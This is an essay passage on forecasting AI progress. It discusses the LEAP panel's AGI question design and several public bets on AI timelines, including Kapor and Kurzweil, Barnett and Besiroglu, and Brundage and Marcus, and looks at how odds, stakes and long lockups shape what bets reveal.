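LEAP lets its own panel decide when AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The answer doesn't depend on a single judge or on a single benchmark that could saturate. But a footnote to the same post describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That is much harder, so a panellist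 in 2040 could reasonably vote either way depending on which version she had read.

The rule also mixes two forecasts, one about AI and one about the panel. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. She thinks the panel would announce AGI 80% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. Her answer should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%.

The LEAP question about "rapid" progress by 2030, which readers criticised in November 2025, went further wrong because it asked for a share of the panel's votes, not a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She could answer in three ways:

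- 27.5%, if she averages over both cases;
- 10%, if she names the likeliest result;
- 25%, if she misreads the question and gives her own probability.

At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it this way. Nobody knows how many others did, so the average answer of 23% is hard to interpret.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that it needs answers it can score and reward, and that the pace of progress has no official measurement. That is a fair point, but the institute could have followed the critics' suggestion and asked each panellist both for her own probability, which nobody could score, and for a prediction of the vote, which it could score. The later AGI question avoids part of the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote.

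### What bets reveal

Two people who bet must agree on a question, a deadline and a way to settle disputes. The odds they accept also limit the probability each can assign to the outcome. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 should think her chance of winning is above 20%, and the other person should think it is lower.

| Bet | The faster side wins if | Stakes (faster side first) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
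| Kurzweil against Kapor, 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test by 2029 | $10,000 against $10,000 | Running |
| Two takers against Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At least two of seven milestones happen by 2026 (or 2030) | Even (or 3 to 1 against the takers) | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Brundage against Marcus, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | Running |
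| MacAskill and two others against Moll and Ho, 2026 | US output per person grows 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | Running |

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Ray Kurzweil on whether a computer will pass the Turing test. They made the bet through Long Bets, a website that collects the stakes in advance and gives the winnings to charity. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. This is much harder than Turing's five-minute test, and the terms are still in force after more than two decades of argument about what the Turing test means.

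Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet in response to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Their seven milestones included benchmark scores, a $1 billion training run and a robot that could load, unload and stack dishes without breaking any. Critics pointed out that the terms didn't match the post's estimate, because a taker needed to be more than 50% sure of two milestones by 2026, or more than 75% sure by 2030, while the 30% figure was for a different outcome. Barnett replied that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them likely.

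Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, two years or more before the earlier deadline. Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with longer timelines. They had chosen milestones that sounded impressive without checking how close AI was to reaching them. One was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%, and the trend already pointed above 90% within a few years. The loss doesn't prove that AGI is near, since Barnett had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. But the bet produced two dated, public changes of mind, which comment threads rarely do.

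The bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, covers broader tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they describe four of the ten tasks as things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. They describe two as needing expert skill and four as at the limit of human ability. Judges decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, even if nobody has tried.

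Brundage's side of the bet is harder to win than "eight of ten" suggests, because three of the tasks are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and he needs at least one of them. If each of the other seven had an independent 95% chance, all seven would succeed only 70% of the time. At 10 to 1, he needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

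The stakes are weaker evidence of Brundage's and Marcus's beliefs than they appear. Both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so if Brundage loses, he gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus could have accepted these odds even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance of winning, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from them. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a more informative forecast from Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Some details of the bet are also unfinished. The task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check still allows "N [TBA]" extra pages of background reading.

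### Locked-up money

A long bet, unlike a short one, can be a poor investment even for someone certain to win. On Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 terms, a taker risked $3,000 for almost eight years to win $1,000, a return of less than 4% a year. If she had to hand over the $3,000 at the start, she would have earned more, about $1,370, from a fund that grew by 5% a year. One commenter raised this objection at the time. Refusing such a bet therefore doesn't show that a person lacks confidence.

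The same problem distorts market prices. Suppose a market gives some event a 5% chance of happening by 2040, and a trader in 2026 knows that it won't happen. She can pay 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 14 years, a return of about 0.4% a year. She has better uses for her money, so she doesn't buy, and the price stays at 5%. A 5% price on a distant event may mean only that nobody finds it worthwhile to correct.

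Besiroglu proposed replacing one long bet with a series of two-year contracts. The parties to the 2026 growth bet instead kept their money and indexed the amounts to inflation, but they must trust each other to pay as much as eight years later. A subtler distortion remains despite the indexing, because the side betting on faster growth collects only if the economy has boomed, when they will probably be richer and an extra $100,000 will matter less to them. They may therefore have wanted to be well over 20% confident of a boom before accepting.

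Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she is right, so under ordinary terms she could only lose. Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The arrangement amounts to a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if he is right. What it implies about his beliefs depends on how much he prefers money now to money later. If $100 in 2017 was worth as much to him as $100 in 2030, he comes out ahead on average only if the chance of catastrophe he assigns is above 50%. If he discounts the future by 2% a year, $100 in 2017 was worth $129 in 2030 to him, and the threshold falls to 35%. He also has to spend the money before 2030 to benefit from being right. A commenter on Barnett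 and Besiroglu's post pointed out that a pessimist who could borrow more cheaply from a bank would do better there. Betting on an earlier milestone, which both sides would live to see, is often simpler.

### What a comment thread could adopt

Commenters can do some of this without money, a panel or a tree. The easiest change is for anyone who makes a prediction to include a date, a source and a probability, and for anyone who disagrees to give their own probability for the same question before arguing. The two probabilities can be scored later, which is usually impossible with two essays on slightly different questions.

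People who find it awkward to give exact probabilities could copy the format of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). It lists two tasks in each of five categories (game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Forecasters only have to choose suitable tasks, and the results can show whether they expected too much or too little progress. If they are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. One year's results are noisy, though. Even if 80% is exactly right and the five easier tasks are independent, there is a 33% chance that AI does all of them and a 26% chance that it does three or fewer.

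Someone then has to check the predictions. A yearly thread could collect those whose deadlines have passed, with archived copies of the originals. A language model could do most of the looking up for a few cents per thread, as in Karpathy's experiment. Its grades would be more reliable than in that experiment, because the commenters would already have said what they were predicting and which source to judge it by.

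The sceptic from the start of this section could state his view in a comment slightly longer than the original: "Language models are a dead end. I give them a 20% chance of passing my 20 office tasks by the end of 2027, and if they do, I'll raise my probability of AGI by 2040 from 10% to 26%."
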